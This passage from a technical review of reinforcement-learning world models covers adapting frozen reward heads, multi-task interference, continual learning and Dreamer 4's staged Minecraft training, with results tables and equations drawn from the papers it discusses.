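| Crossing two rooms | 0.80 | 0.56 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Two-joint arm | 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.76 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Reaching above a cube | 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

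Adaptation helped in all eight cases and raised the average score from 0.267 to 0.678. The adapted scores are the best of ten evaluations during adaptation, so they slightly overstate performance, but the average over the whole run was still 0.571. A model-free policy that kept learning from the true rewards averaged only 0.307 at its best.

In the block-pushing row, the adapted model unexpectedly did better under the new physics than the frozen model did under the old. This may be partly because the pretraining data contained few good pushes, while the adaptation data came from a planner that was trying to succeed. The reward head also had few good pushes to learn from. Only 114 of the 90,300 frames in its validation data had a score of 0.5 or more, and the head rated such states too low. Freezing a head fitted after pretraining preserves any errors caused by gaps in its labelled examples.

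Zhang and colleagues also tested AdaJEPA, a related method that discards what it has learned after every episode. It scored 0.299 with the encoder frozen and 0.297 with the encoder's last layer trained slightly, so small changes to the encoder need not ruin a frozen reward head. This is a mild test, because the encoder's learning rate was a fiftieth of the predictor's and every episode started from the original weights.

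The other test has no reward head. *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, November 2026) uses a large pretrained model that predicts image features from two cameras. The robot encodes a picture of the goal and chooses the action whose predicted result is closest to the encoded picture in the latent space. The encoded picture therefore replaces the reward head, and it too depends on an unchanged encoder.

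The task was to push a box straight to a marker. A hidden weight shifted the box's centre of mass, or a cloth under half of the track changed the friction. Suliga and colleagues froze the whole model and added corrections inside the predictor and to its output. These corrections had about 29 million parameters, or 4.5% of the predictor's size. They trained them on three robot episodes, a total of 24 camera frames.

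| Success on the real robot, 30 attempts | Hidden weight | Cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0% | 3.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 20% | 100% |
| Corrections at both points | 90% | 100% |

The frozen model had succeeded in 86.7% of attempts with the normal box. In simulation, the corrections recovered less, reaching 56.7% with the hidden weight, and the three training runs differed a lot. Full fine-tuning did equally well on the cloth, so freezing isn't always necessary.

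Forecast error can be a poor measure of how well a reused model supports control. Suliga and colleagues trained a second set of corrections on the normal box. When tested with the hidden weight, these removed most of the prediction error that the specialised corrections removed, but the simulated robot succeeded in only 6% of attempts, compared with 72% using the specialised corrections. Most of the error was apparently a general mismatch that did not affect the choice of action. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly found that lower prediction loss did not guarantee more successful navigation in models that infer the new physics from recent experience with all weights frozen.

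### Which parts can stay frozen together

The encoder and the reward head are the safest pair to freeze if the new observations resemble those the encoder was trained on, which may not be true for a robot with a different body. The dynamics can then adapt without changes to the heads, as long as the dynamics are trained to predict the frozen encoder's outputs and the heads take no other input. DreamerV3's heads also take the recurrent state as input, so an agent of this kind needs either some new rewards to update its reward head or a limit on how far adaptation can shift the recurrent state.

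The case for keeping the value head is less obvious, because value depends on the physics. A fast trot may have a high value on firm ground and a very low one on Teflon. SimDist could still freeze its value head because it replans at every step and uses values only to compare the ends of short plans, which reach half a second ahead for the walking robot. Levy and colleagues concede that freezing the head can limit performance once the old values no longer separate good outcomes from very good ones. ReDRAW instead retrains its value head inside the corrected model, and a Dreamer agent can do the same.

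SimDist can keep its policy head frozen because the policy only suggests actions for the planner to check. A Dreamer policy acts on its own, so it has to be retrained.

Adapting the dynamics while keeping the reward head would be especially useful for a model with several reward heads. If they all read the same frozen latent space, a single correction to the dynamics for a worn motor or a heavier load should fix the predictions for every task. These experiments didn't test this, because each used only one task per model.

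## Experiments that train one model on many tasks at once

A world model can serve many reward heads only if one set of weights can model the dynamics of every task. This is nearly automatic when the tasks share a robot and a room, since there is only one set of dynamics to learn. It is much less certain when the tasks differ in body, physics or appearance, and results from training one model on such mixtures have varied widely.

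### Six control tasks in one PlaNet model

In 2018, Hafner and colleagues trained a single PlaNet agent on six DeepMind Control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, running as a simulated cheetah, walking on two legs, reaching with a two-joint arm, spinning an object with a finger and catching a ball in a cup. They padded the shorter action vectors and left the agent to recognise the task from the images, as Sasso and colleagues later did with Dreamer.

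A shared agent learned all six tasks, moderately more slowly than six agents trained individually. Part of the slowdown may come from the training schedule. A single-task agent performed 100 updates for each new episode, while the shared agent performed 100 updates for every six episodes, one per task. The shared agent therefore made one-sixth as many updates per episode.

The run shows that one RSSM can predict six different bodies and their rewards. It gives no evidence that training on one task helped with another. This isn't surprising, because a model can learn little about a walking robot from a pole on a cart.

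### Interference in mazes and shooting games

Schiewer and Wiskott (2021), in *Modular Networks Prevent Catastrophic Interference in Model-Based Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared one shared dynamics model with a set of separate models, one per task. Both designs had the same total number of weights, so each separate model was much smaller than the shared one. A classifier network used the stream of images and actions to choose among the separate models. Both designs received the correct task labels during training.

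They ran two experiments:

- **Three mazes** of 10 × 10 cells, where the agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. Views from different mazes look much alike.
- **Two rooms in VizDoom**, a platform built on the shooting game Doom. In one room the agent has to shoot a monster, and in the other it dodges fireballs, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment.

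The training data came from random actions, about 30,000 steps per maze and 200,000 per room. The agents had no policy head and planned by search. In the mazes, the planner chose the actions for the whole episode, up to 100 steps, from the first image alone. In the rooms, it made a new plan every 30 steps.

The two designs did about equally well in the easiest maze, but the separate models earned significantly more reward in the other two mazes and in both VizDoom rooms. The statistical tests compare episodes, all of which came from three training runs in the mazes and a single run in VizDoom, so they provide little evidence about how much the result would change with different random starting weights.

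Schiewer and Wiskott then looked for the cause by turning imagined maze trajectories back into images and matching them against every possible view. The shared model more often produced views that exist in no maze, and it sometimes produced views from the wrong maze. In the worst cases, a trajectory began in one maze and continued in another, so the planner could find rewards that weren't there.

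### Whether the two results conflict

Differences in how the agents used their models explain much of the apparent conflict. PlaNet predicts 12 steps ahead and makes a new plan after every action, so each new image corrects any confusion about the task. If a model had a 1% chance of slipping into the wrong task at each predicted step, it would still be in the right one 89% of the time after 12 steps, but only 37% of the time after 100. Schiewer and Wiskott avoided frequent replanning because they wanted to test the dynamics, not the planner's ability to recover.

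Task similarity also matters, because similar tasks offer more to share but are easier to confuse. PlaNet's six tasks look completely different, so a single image is enough to identify the task. The mazes share their basic physics, which ought to favour a shared model, but they look so alike that the model confuses them.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the two VizDoom rooms are easy to tell apart and the shared model still did worse in both. The experiments also made different comparisons. Hafner and colleagues compared their shared model with six full-sized ones and found that it learned more slowly, which may itself be a mild form of interference. Task similarity remains a plausible explanation, but neither experiment tested it by varying similarity while keeping the planner fixed.

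### How gradients from different tasks conflict

The toy agent on the line shows how interference arises during training. Suppose its dynamics model is s′ = s + wa, with one learned weight w. In one task the agent moves freely, so the correct w is 1. In the other it carries a load that halves its steps, so the correct w is 0.5. If all actions have size 1, the two squared errors are (w − 1)² and (w − 0.5)².

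At w = 0.75 the gradients are −0.5 and 0.5, so they cancel and training stops with the model wrong by a quarter of a step in both tasks. If the first task's loss counts ten times as much, w settles at about 0.95. The model is then nearly right without the load, but it predicts steps for the loaded agent that are almost twice as long as its actual steps.

With many weights, each task's gradient is a vector. Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model for All Tasks*, define a gradient conflict between tasks i and j as a negative cosine similarity:

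$$\cos(g_i, g_j) = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|} < 0$$

When the cosine between two tasks' gradients is negative, a small update that follows one task's gradient increases the other task's loss. In the toy model the cosine is −1, the worst possible value.

An input that reveals whether the agent carries a load would let the model predict both tasks correctly, and PlaNet's images provide this kind of information. But the tasks still conflict during training, because training on either one adjusts many of the same weights, and a task with large errors can dominate the rest.

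### Separate encoders and dynamics for groups of tasks

*Mixture-of-World Models* goes further than a label by giving tasks partly separate networks. Its agent, MoW, extends STORM, a relative of DreamerV3 that also trains its policy on imagined trajectories but uses a Transformer in place of the recurrent network. MoW has three kinds of component:

- **Networks for a group of tasks.** Each group has its own encoder, image decoder, forecast network, and reward, continue and value heads. There are 12 groups for 26 Atari games and 20 for the 50 Meta-World tasks.
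- **Expert Transformers.** These predict the dynamics. A learned vector for each task selects 3 of 12 experts for Atari or 4 of 20 for Meta-World.
- **Networks for all tasks.** One further Transformer combines the experts' outputs, and one policy head chooses the actions.

To form the groups, the researchers train a single encoder and one set of heads on random experience from every task for 5,000 steps, then group tasks with similar gradients. Dividing the tasks at random into the same number of groups gave worse results. A further loss trains the model to identify the task from its hidden state, which addresses the confusion that Schiewer and Wiskott observed.

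With 100,000 decisions per Atari game, MoW averaged 110.4% of human performance. Twenty-six separate STORM models averaged 114.2% when the researchers reran them. Together, the STORM models took up about twice as much storage as MoW. MoW scored higher on 13 games, lower on 12 and the same on one. STORM's original average was higher, at 126.7%, so the gap may be wider than in the rerun.

On Meta-World, MoW learned from images and succeeded in 74.5% of attempts after 300,000 steps per task. MOORE, the best model-free method in the comparison, reached 72.9% with nearly seven times as much experience, although it received the simulator's state instead of images. MoW's episodes were more than three times as long, which gave it more time to succeed, so I would treat this as evidence that MoW learns efficiently, but not that it clearly outperforms MOORE.

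The ablations give the most direct evidence on whether one set of weights is enough. An ordinary STORM model with a task label failed to learn the 26 games effectively, even with several encoders, and its dynamics errors stayed high. Removing MoW's expert Transformers hurt performance much more than removing the shared one, so on Atari most of the useful dynamics knowledge seems to be specific to a few games.

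### A shared planner that collapses

Pu and colleagues studied the same problem in UniZero, which belongs to the MuZero family rather than the Dreamer family. It therefore chooses actions by tree search and has no image decoder. Its Transformer learns to predict rewards, values, policies and the next latent state.

They trained one UniZero model on eight Atari games. Pong and Hero improved steadily, but Seaquest and Chopper Command improved at first and then collapsed. Two internal measurements rose sharply at the same time:

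- **The latent norm**, or the length of the latent vector. Uncontrolled growth is a common sign of unstable training.
- **The share of dormant neurons**, whose activations stay close to zero. A network with many of them has lost some of its capacity to learn.

Pu and colleagues think that gradients from the easy games overwhelm those from the hard ones, and that the shared network then fails to keep enough different features. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Another of their tests gives it some support, because a normalisation method that limits the size of the latent vector prevented the collapse, although final scores were lower than with their preferred design.

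The original *UniZero* (2024) paper reports a more favourable result, with one model trained on eight Atari games matching the average score of separately trained models. The two accounts may be compatible, because an average can hide a collapse in performance on one or two games, and a shorter run might end before the collapse happens.

Pu and colleagues tried five changes to the model. A task label sped up early learning on easy games but did little for the hard ones. A different image encoder made no significant difference. A method for correcting the gradients made each training step take about 40% longer, with inconsistent benefits. The normalisation method had the drawback described above. The clearest improvement came from a mixture of experts, which replaces some layers of the Transformer with several parallel networks and uses only a few of them for each input.

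The resulting agent, ScaleZero, roughly matches separate UniZero models:

| Test | Measure | One model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoW, 26 Atari games | mean, % of human | 110.4 | 114.2 |
| | median, % of human | 37.7 | 42.5 |
| ScaleZero, 26 Atari games | mean, % of human | 39 | 38 |
| | median, % of human | 16 | 21 |
| ScaleZero, 18 control tasks | mean score | 770 | 787 |
| | median score | 887 | 875 |

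The Atari medians matter because a few games dominate the means. Boxing and Krull alone account for about two-fifths of MoW's total. The ordinary shared UniZero model also had a median of 16%, with a mean of 31%, so ScaleZero's gain on Atari came from some games, while the typical game's score stayed about the same.

A second version of ScaleZero stops collecting data for tasks it has solved. It also freezes its existing weights in stages and adds small trainable corrections for the remaining tasks. On the control tasks, this version reached the target performance with 71.5% of the interactions.

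### What modular designs give up

Pu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gradient conflict between two tasks, based on how much the tasks' experts overlap. If the tasks share no experts, the limit is zero. If each task uses two experts equally, they share one, and the gradients are equal in size, the limit is half the largest conflict on any single expert. Reducing this upper limit doesn't guarantee less conflict in practice, but they also measured less of it.

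The same overlap determines how much training on one task can help with another. Two tasks that share no experts don't interfere with each other in those layers, but neither benefits there from the other's data. This matters little on Atari, where the games have little in common. If fifty tasks used the same robot arm and shared no experts, the model would have to learn the arm's movements fifty times.

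Separating tasks into groups also weakens the case for adding new heads. MoW's groups have different encoders, so the same latent vector can mean different things in two groups, and a reward head trained in one can't simply be moved to the other. Each dynamics model would need its own correction for a worn motor. A new task has no group or task vector, so someone has to decide which group it belongs to.

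Schiewer and Wiskott left their dynamics models unconnected so that they could retrain for one task, or combine models in new ways, without disturbing the others. This design suits a fixed list of known tasks better than a stream of new goals in one environment.

These experiments test whether one model can handle many tasks, which a shared model with many heads must be able to do. They don't show that a head for a new reward would work, because none of them froze the jointly trained model and added one.

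### Learning tasks one after another

An agent may also learn its tasks one after another, and training on a new task can then erase what it learned on an old one. In *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022) tested DreamerV2 in this setting. They stored experience from earlier tasks and kept training one world model on it, without telling the agent when the task changed.

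In MiniGrid, the agent trained for 750,000 steps on each of three tasks: opening a door with a key, crossing a room with walls and crossing a room with lava. Its final average score across them was 0.72, compared with 0.03 for CLEAR, a model-free agent that also replays old experience. With ten times as many steps, CLEAR reached 0.64. DreamerV2 also learned the tasks better in sequence than separately, probably because the levels look alike and the model did not have to learn to predict each new one from scratch.

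The Dreamer agent forgot more on four harder MiniHack tasks, where the store of experience was too small to keep everything and discarded the oldest data first. Kessler and colleagues replaced this rule with reservoir sampling, which gives every episode so far the same chance of being in the store. If the store holds 1,000 episodes, the 4,000th enters with probability 1/4 and replaces a random one. This change reliably reduced forgetting, and they named the resulting agent Continual-Dreamer.

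Reservoir sampling works less well when the tasks have very different lengths. In one test, the agent spent 400,000 steps on the first task and 2.4 million on the second, with room to store only 400,000 steps. The first task made up a seventh of the total experience, and the agent forgot it. A larger store prevented forgetting, but the agent learned new tasks more slowly and failed to solve the hardest ones.

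Replay causes a different problem when only the goal changes. Kessler and colleagues trained DreamerV2, with Plan2Explore's exploration bonus, on a four-room environment for a million steps, then moved the goal and trained for another million. In nearly every run the agent could solve only one of the two tasks. The old and new data give different rewards for the same place, and without a task label the reward head can't fit both. If half the data come from each task, its best prediction is a reward of 0.5 at both goals.

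*Same State, Different Task* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, distinguishes this interference from forgetting. More replay can't help, because no single output for the same state is right for both tasks. The agent needs either separate weights for each task or an input that identifies the task. For a world model, separate reward, policy and value heads should be enough, since only the goal differs between tasks.

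### Which part of the agent forgets

Nijjer (July 2026) examined the parts of a DreamerV3 agent separately in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*. The agent learned four MiniGrid tasks in sequence and kept all its experience. In all three runs it retained three of the tasks but lost much of its ability to cross a room with walls, with final scores of 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 on that task.

The policy head had deteriorated on this task, but the world model had not. Its reward head still separated successful steps from unrewarded ones as well as it had just after learning the task, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.06 between the two measurements. The value and continue heads also remained accurate.

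Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on imagined trajectories, with no new interaction. Two methods started from the same states:

- **DreamerV3's usual training** failed to restore the skill reliably in any of the three runs within 20,000 updates. One run reached 0.84 and fell back to 0.38, and another dropped to zero and damaged the agent's performance on other tasks.
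- **Self-imitation** scored imagined trajectories with the frozen reward and value heads, then trained the policy to copy the best quarter. It restored the skill in all three runs within 7,500 updates, to scores between 0.85 and 0.92.

Regular self-imitation on old tasks during training kept the agent from forgetting them. After every 2,000 steps on a new task, the agent practised each old one in imagination for 50 updates. In all three runs it retained all four tasks, using about 15% more computation. Copying successful recorded episodes also worked, but it averaged 0.68 on the difficult crossing task, compared with 0.82 for imagined practice.

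The evidence comes from one small model, simple grid worlds and three runs per method, but it supports the idea that one set of dynamics weights and one reward head can retain several visually distinct tasks if the agent keeps replaying their data. It also suggests that retraining the policy in imagination, which every Dreamer head swap requires, can fail even when the frozen model is accurate. However, the failed runs started from a policy that had drifted towards other tasks, so a newly initialised policy head might behave differently.

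## Large pretrained models with small task heads

The shared models in the multi-task experiments learned from rewards throughout training. Another approach is to train a large world model on recordings without a specific task, then add the reward, policy and value heads.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues released in September 2025, follows this order. It has about 2 billion parameters and learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game until its final test. Its training has three phases:

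1. **World model pretraining.** The model learns to predict video from past frames and actions.
2. **Agent fine-tuning.** The agent gains reward and policy heads for 20 tasks, which train together with the world model.
3. **Imagination training.** The world model stays fixed, and only the policy head and a new value head change.

### Phase one: predicting video

A 400-million-parameter network called the tokenizer compresses each frame of 360 × 640 pixels into 256 vectors of 32 numbers, or 8,192 numbers in total, about 84 times fewer than the frame contains. During training, its encoder receives images with a random share of patches missing, up to 90%, and its image decoder reconstructs the whole frame. Hafner and colleagues then freeze the tokenizer.

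Rewards therefore never influence how Dreamer 4 encodes an image. This avoids the specialisation that worried Ha and Schmidhuber, but it also means the tokenizer isn't trained to identify which small details a later task will need.

The dynamics model is a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters, and it replaces the RSSM. It has no recurrent state and instead uses the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play. To generate the next frame's latent vectors, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. In training, the researchers mix each clean value $x_1$ with noise $x_0$, and the network learns to predict the clean value from the mixture:

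$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

When the model generates a frame, it predicts the clean value, moves part of the way towards it and predicts again:

$$x_{\tau+d} = x_\tau + d\,\frac{\hat x_1 - x_\tau}{1-\tau}$$

Suppose the clean value is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At τ = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1. If the network correctly predicts 0.8, a step of size d = 0.25 moves the value to 0.2, and two more steps bring it to 0.8. In practice, many different frames could have produced the same noisy input, so early predictions are vague and the model normally needs many small steps.

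With 64 steps per frame, the basic version of the model generated only 0.8 frames per second. Using four steps made it faster but gave poor images. The model was therefore trained with shortcut forcing, which gives the network the step size as an input and teaches it to make each large step end where two steps of half the size would. Each frame in a training sequence also has its own noise level, so the model learns to continue from imperfect frames like the ones it generates. With this objective, four steps come close to the quality of 64, and the finished model runs in real time on one GPU.

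The model seems to learn most of what it knows from video without action labels. In one experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of image accuracy, this closed 85% and 100% of the gap between a model trained without actions and one trained with all of them.

In another experiment, they supplied actions only for the game's main world. The model still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two other regions with very different scenery, closing 76% and 80% of the gap. But it generated those regions poorly when its training data contained no video of them. A world model therefore needs video of a place but may not need the actions taken there.

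### Phase two: adding the tasks

In the second phase, the transformer receives extra inputs called agent tokens, which encode the current task. The reward and policy heads are small networks that read the transformer's outputs for these tokens.

The 20 tasks include mining a log, crafting a stick and placing a furnace. The recordings list events such as crafting an item, so the researchers could label each success with a reward. The policy head learns by behavioural cloning, which means copying what the human players did.

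The agent tokens can attend to the images and actions, but the parts of the transformer that predict the next frame can't attend to the agent tokens. If they could, the model might learn that the code for the diamond-mining task itself makes diamonds appear, because in recordings of successful mining the code comes just before a diamond. It might then imagine diamonds whatever the agent did.

The mix of data could cause a similar error. Half of each training batch consists of sequences in which a player completes one of the tasks, and a model trained to predict mostly successes would overestimate the agent's chances. Hafner and colleagues therefore train the video prediction only on the other, ordinary half, and the policy head only on the successful sequences.

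One-way attention prevents the model from using the task as an input when it predicts the next frame. However, phase two trains the whole transformer on video prediction, reward prediction and behavior cloning together, so errors in predicting rewards can also change the weights that predict the next frame. The video loss is included to preserve what the model learned in phase one.

### Phase three: a frozen model and a policy objective based on signs

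In phase three the transformer stays frozen, and the agent trains on imagined trajectories scored with lambda-returns, as in earlier Dreamers. Updating the whole transformer as well improved results slightly, but it took more computation and required keeping the video, reward and cloning losses to preserve what the transformer had learned.

Dreamer 4 drops both the pathwise gradient and DreamerV3's normalised REINFORCE. Its policy objective divides the imagined states into those with a positive advantage, $D^+$, where the lambda-return is at least as high as the value head predicted, and the rest, $D^-$:

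$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} \ln \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\sum \text{KL}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

Minimising this loss makes actions from $D^+$ more likely and actions from $D^-$ less likely. With α = 0.5, the two groups have equal total weight. If four states have advantages of 0.01, 2, 50 and −5, the three positive ones get a weight of about 0.17 each and the negative one gets 0.5. The size of an advantage doesn't affect its weight, so a task with large returns can't outweigh the others.

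The drawback is that an advantage of 0.01 counts as much as one of 50, even if it comes only from noise in the value head. The damage is probably limited by the last term, with β = 0.3, which keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the cloned policy and so to human play, where the world model has plenty of data. A task that no player attempted would have no cloned policy to start from.

### Results in Minecraft

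Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a new world with an empty inventory. They gave it a fixed list of 25 subtasks with counts, starting with mining ten logs and ending with diamonds, so it didn't have to work out the order. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained the item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
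|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cloning with Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Cloning on Dreamer 4's world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Full Dreamer 4 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

As the last two rows show, imagination training barely changed the early milestones but raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29%, and successful runs reached that point in 13 minutes instead of 17. The agent trained in imagination found only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, but the cloned agents found none.

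Pretraining on video helped even more. Behavioral cloning from scratch almost never produced an iron pickaxe, while the same cloning on top of the world model produced one in about one episode in six. Cloning on the world model also beat Gemma 3, a vision-language model that Google trained with far more data and computation. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the world model trained on all the Minecraft recordings and Gemma 3 only on the sequences relevant to the tasks.

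The task codes mattered as well. Without them, cloning on the same pretrained world model produced iron pickaxes in 0.1% of episodes.

Dreamer 4's 0.7% success rate for diamonds isn't comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%. DreamerV3 trained in the game itself, received its inventory as an input and could craft items with a single abstract action. Dreamer 4 receives only images and has to craft by moving the mouse.

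### Dreamer 4 as evidence for head swaps

One frozen transformer supported better policies for 20 tasks, which is encouraging, but phase two had already trained it on those tasks. The researchers did not test a head swap directly, either by adding a 21st task afterwards or by fitting heads to the model from phase one.

The tasks are also closely related, since they share one game and one set of recordings, and many are steps towards getting a diamond. Players had already completed them, so the data contained both successes to reward and actions to copy. Goals that players rarely pursued would be harder to learn.

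The world model has gaps that would affect some new rewards more than others. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 for the best rival model. But items in the imagined inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, which would cause errors in a reward head that counts them. The model's memory of 9.6 seconds would also be too short for a reward for returning to a furnace the agent left a minute ago.

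### A reproduction on 200 tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a smaller, 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4's world model on a much more varied set of 200 tasks, covering robot arms, walking robots, mazes and arcade games. They held out ten more tasks. They studied the model's predictions and chose actions by search, so they did not test imagination training.

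One of Hansen and Wang's experiments bears on phase two. They trained the pretrained dynamics model for another 30,000 steps, once with a reward head whose gradients reached the dynamics and once without rewards. Compared with a baseline that repeats the last frame, the version trained with rewards scored 3.14 decibels higher and the version without them 3.01 higher, averaged over the 200 tasks. They found no significant difference between the two on any measure.

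Reward gradients therefore probably did little harm to Dreamer 4's general predictions. The result is weaker evidence on whether a reward head works as well without those gradients, because Hansen and Wang compared video predictions, not reward predictions. The gradients also came from 200 different rewards, which may specialize the model less than a single reward would.

Hansen and Wang also sorted the model's failures into three kinds:

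- **Wrong perception.** The tokenizer reconstructs something it knows instead of what is there. For example, it may draw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from training.
- **Ignored actions.** The predicted video looks plausible but hardly changes when the actions do.
- **Diverging scenes.** Something impossible happens during a longer prediction, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

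They attribute all three failures to poor data coverage, since the errors clustered in states that were rare in the training data. The number of frames recorded for a task barely predicted these failures, so a large dataset can still leave out important situations.

Three signals from the model itself predicted the errors much better. They measure how much a predicted frame changes after decoding and encoding it again, how unstable a prediction remains during denoising, and how much it varies with the random noise. After adjustment for movement in the scene, each signal's correlation with the actual error was about 0.8 in absolute value on 9,000 test sequences. For diverging scenes, though, a simple measure of movement was about as good a detector.

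These signals need no labels, so an agent could compute them while it practises a new task in imagination. This would help detect when a new reward leads the policy into states where the model is unreliable.

### Unseen tasks and the frozen tokenizer

In the ten held-out tasks, the scene is new too. Hansen and Wang collected 50 episodes per task in several ways and trained the model further on them. Reconstruction quality is in decibels, and an increase of 20 decibels means the squared error is 100 times smaller. The task score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

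| Further training on the new tasks | Reconstruction | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| Dynamics only, random actions | 17.2 | – |
| Tokenizer and dynamics, random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Tokenizer and dynamics, curiosity | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| Tokenizer and dynamics, expert actions | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Tokenizer and dynamics, all data combined | 37.9 | 0.390 |

The tokenizer reached about 38 decibels on familiar tasks. Training the dynamics further with the tokenizer frozen left predictions on the new tasks far worse than repeating the last frame. A new head on this model would have received an encoding of the wrong scene. Freezing a tokenizer is therefore safe only when the new task looks like the training data.

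A tokenizer trained on far more varied video could solve this. The tokenizer from Wan 2.1, a large video generator, reached 36.6 decibels on the new tasks without further training, slightly higher than on the old ones. Hansen and Wang's own tokenizer did better after they trained it on the new scenes.

Despite its poor images, the unadapted model had more than twice the task score of random actions, perhaps because the search starts from the actions of a cloned policy that reads a text description of the task. Training on random episodes greatly improved the images but lowered the score. Each task had only three test episodes, so small differences mean little, but better video doesn't guarantee better control.

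### Newt, a large model without an image decoder

Hansen and Wang built their dataset on the 200-task benchmark introduced in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025). The same paper presents Newt, a single agent that receives a description of each task in words. Newt first learns from demonstrations, then practises all the tasks together in their environments.

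Newt extends *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024), which has no image decoder, so its latent state need not retain details that none of the tasks use. By the reasoning of Grimm and colleagues, a model trained on 200 varied tasks should be able to discard less than a model trained on one.

Newt's developers still do not expect reliable results on unseen tasks without some fine-tuning, according to the model card for its trained weights on AlphaNeural. The Dreamer 4 reproduction also needed further training on unseen tasks, so the image decoder alone can't explain why a model succeeds or fails on a new task.

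Fine-tuning a shared model can also make it worse at tasks it has already learned. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) adapts TD-MPC2 models that have learned 70 tasks to ten new tasks at once, using a method meant to preserve performance on the original ones.

### Pretraining an RSSM on mixed recordings

Pretraining without rewards can work with an older Dreamer design too. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) enlarged DreamerV3's RSSM to 280 million parameters and removed every task-related loss. They trained one model on 10,000 episodes from the DeepMind Control Suite and another on 50,000 from Meta-World, and padded the action vectors to a common length.

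For each of 72 tasks, they then added a new reward head and new policy and value heads, and trained everything on 150,000 samples from the environment. The pretrained agent roughly doubled DreamerV3's average:

| Benchmark | Pretrained model | DreamerV3 from scratch | DrQ-v2 from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 50 tasks (success) | 75% | 36% | 44% |
| DeepMind Control, 22 tasks (score) | 631 | 321 | 226 |

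DrQ-v2, a model-free agent, needed a million samples to reach a 75% success rate on Meta-World. On the control tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 542 after 500,000 samples, still behind the pretrained model. The pretrained model scored 934 on making a four-legged robot walk, against DreamerV3's 145, but 526 on making the cheetah run, against DreamerV3's 621.

Only part of this gain comes from the pretrained weights. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning failed to speed up learning on many tasks. Fine-tuning helped when the recordings came from agents that had explored widely, as for the two-legged robot, but not on Meta-World tasks with narrower data. The new agent at first visited places that the recordings barely covered. The world model then trained on this small set of new experience and forgot what it had learned about the rest.

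They added two remedies, both of which reuse the old recordings as well as the model:

- **Rehearsal.** The agent searches the recordings for episodes whose first image resembles the new task's, and keeps training on them. They also supply more varied starting points for imagined trajectories.
- **Guidance.** A policy cloned from these episodes controls the robot for part of the time early in training, which leads the agent to situations the model already knows.

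The Meta-World recordings came from agents that had learned the same 50 tasks, with noise added to their actions. The recordings had no reward labels, but some contained partial or complete solutions. The Meta-World results are therefore evidence that unlabelled data can be reused, but only weak evidence that the model could handle a goal absent from the recordings. The control recordings are a stricter test because they came from curious agents with no task.

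Zhao and colleagues also varied which parts of the model could keep learning on the four-legged robot's walking task, and training all of them worked best. This result comes from one task, but it agrees with what Rajeswar and colleagues found after exploration without rewards.

### Replacing the reward head with a vision-language model

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAW-Dream, which trains a robot policy inside a frozen video model without a task-specific reward head. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, takes each imagined video and a written instruction and outputs whether the robot succeeded, so a new task requires only a new instruction.

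This reward model reads images instead of the latent state, so changes to the latent space can't break it the way they break a frozen reward head. However, the agent has to turn every imagined trajectory into video and run a large model on it. Training took about two days on eight powerful GPUs.

The video model began as Wan 2.1, a video generator. Wang and colleagues trained it to respond to a simulated robot arm's actions, using noisy attempts at 90 tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark. They tested it on four groups of ten tasks it had never seen. The policy, which can follow written instructions, learned from one demonstration per new task and then practised in imagination.

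Policy training compares eight imagined attempts at a time and makes the actions of the successful ones more likely, which requires no value head. The video model replays the actions from each apparent success with different random noise. If Qwen3-VL judges the replay a failure, the attempt doesn't count, since its success was probably an artefact of the video model.

| Agent | Real episodes per group of tasks | Average success |
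|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per task | 10 | 43.4% |
| The same, plus RAW-Dream with a frozen video model | 10 | 52.3% |
| The same, with the video model also trained on the demonstrations | 10 | 57.1% |
| The same, with the video model trained on 500 more attempts | 510 | 66.0% |
| Practice in the simulator with true rewards | 2,570 | 58.8% |

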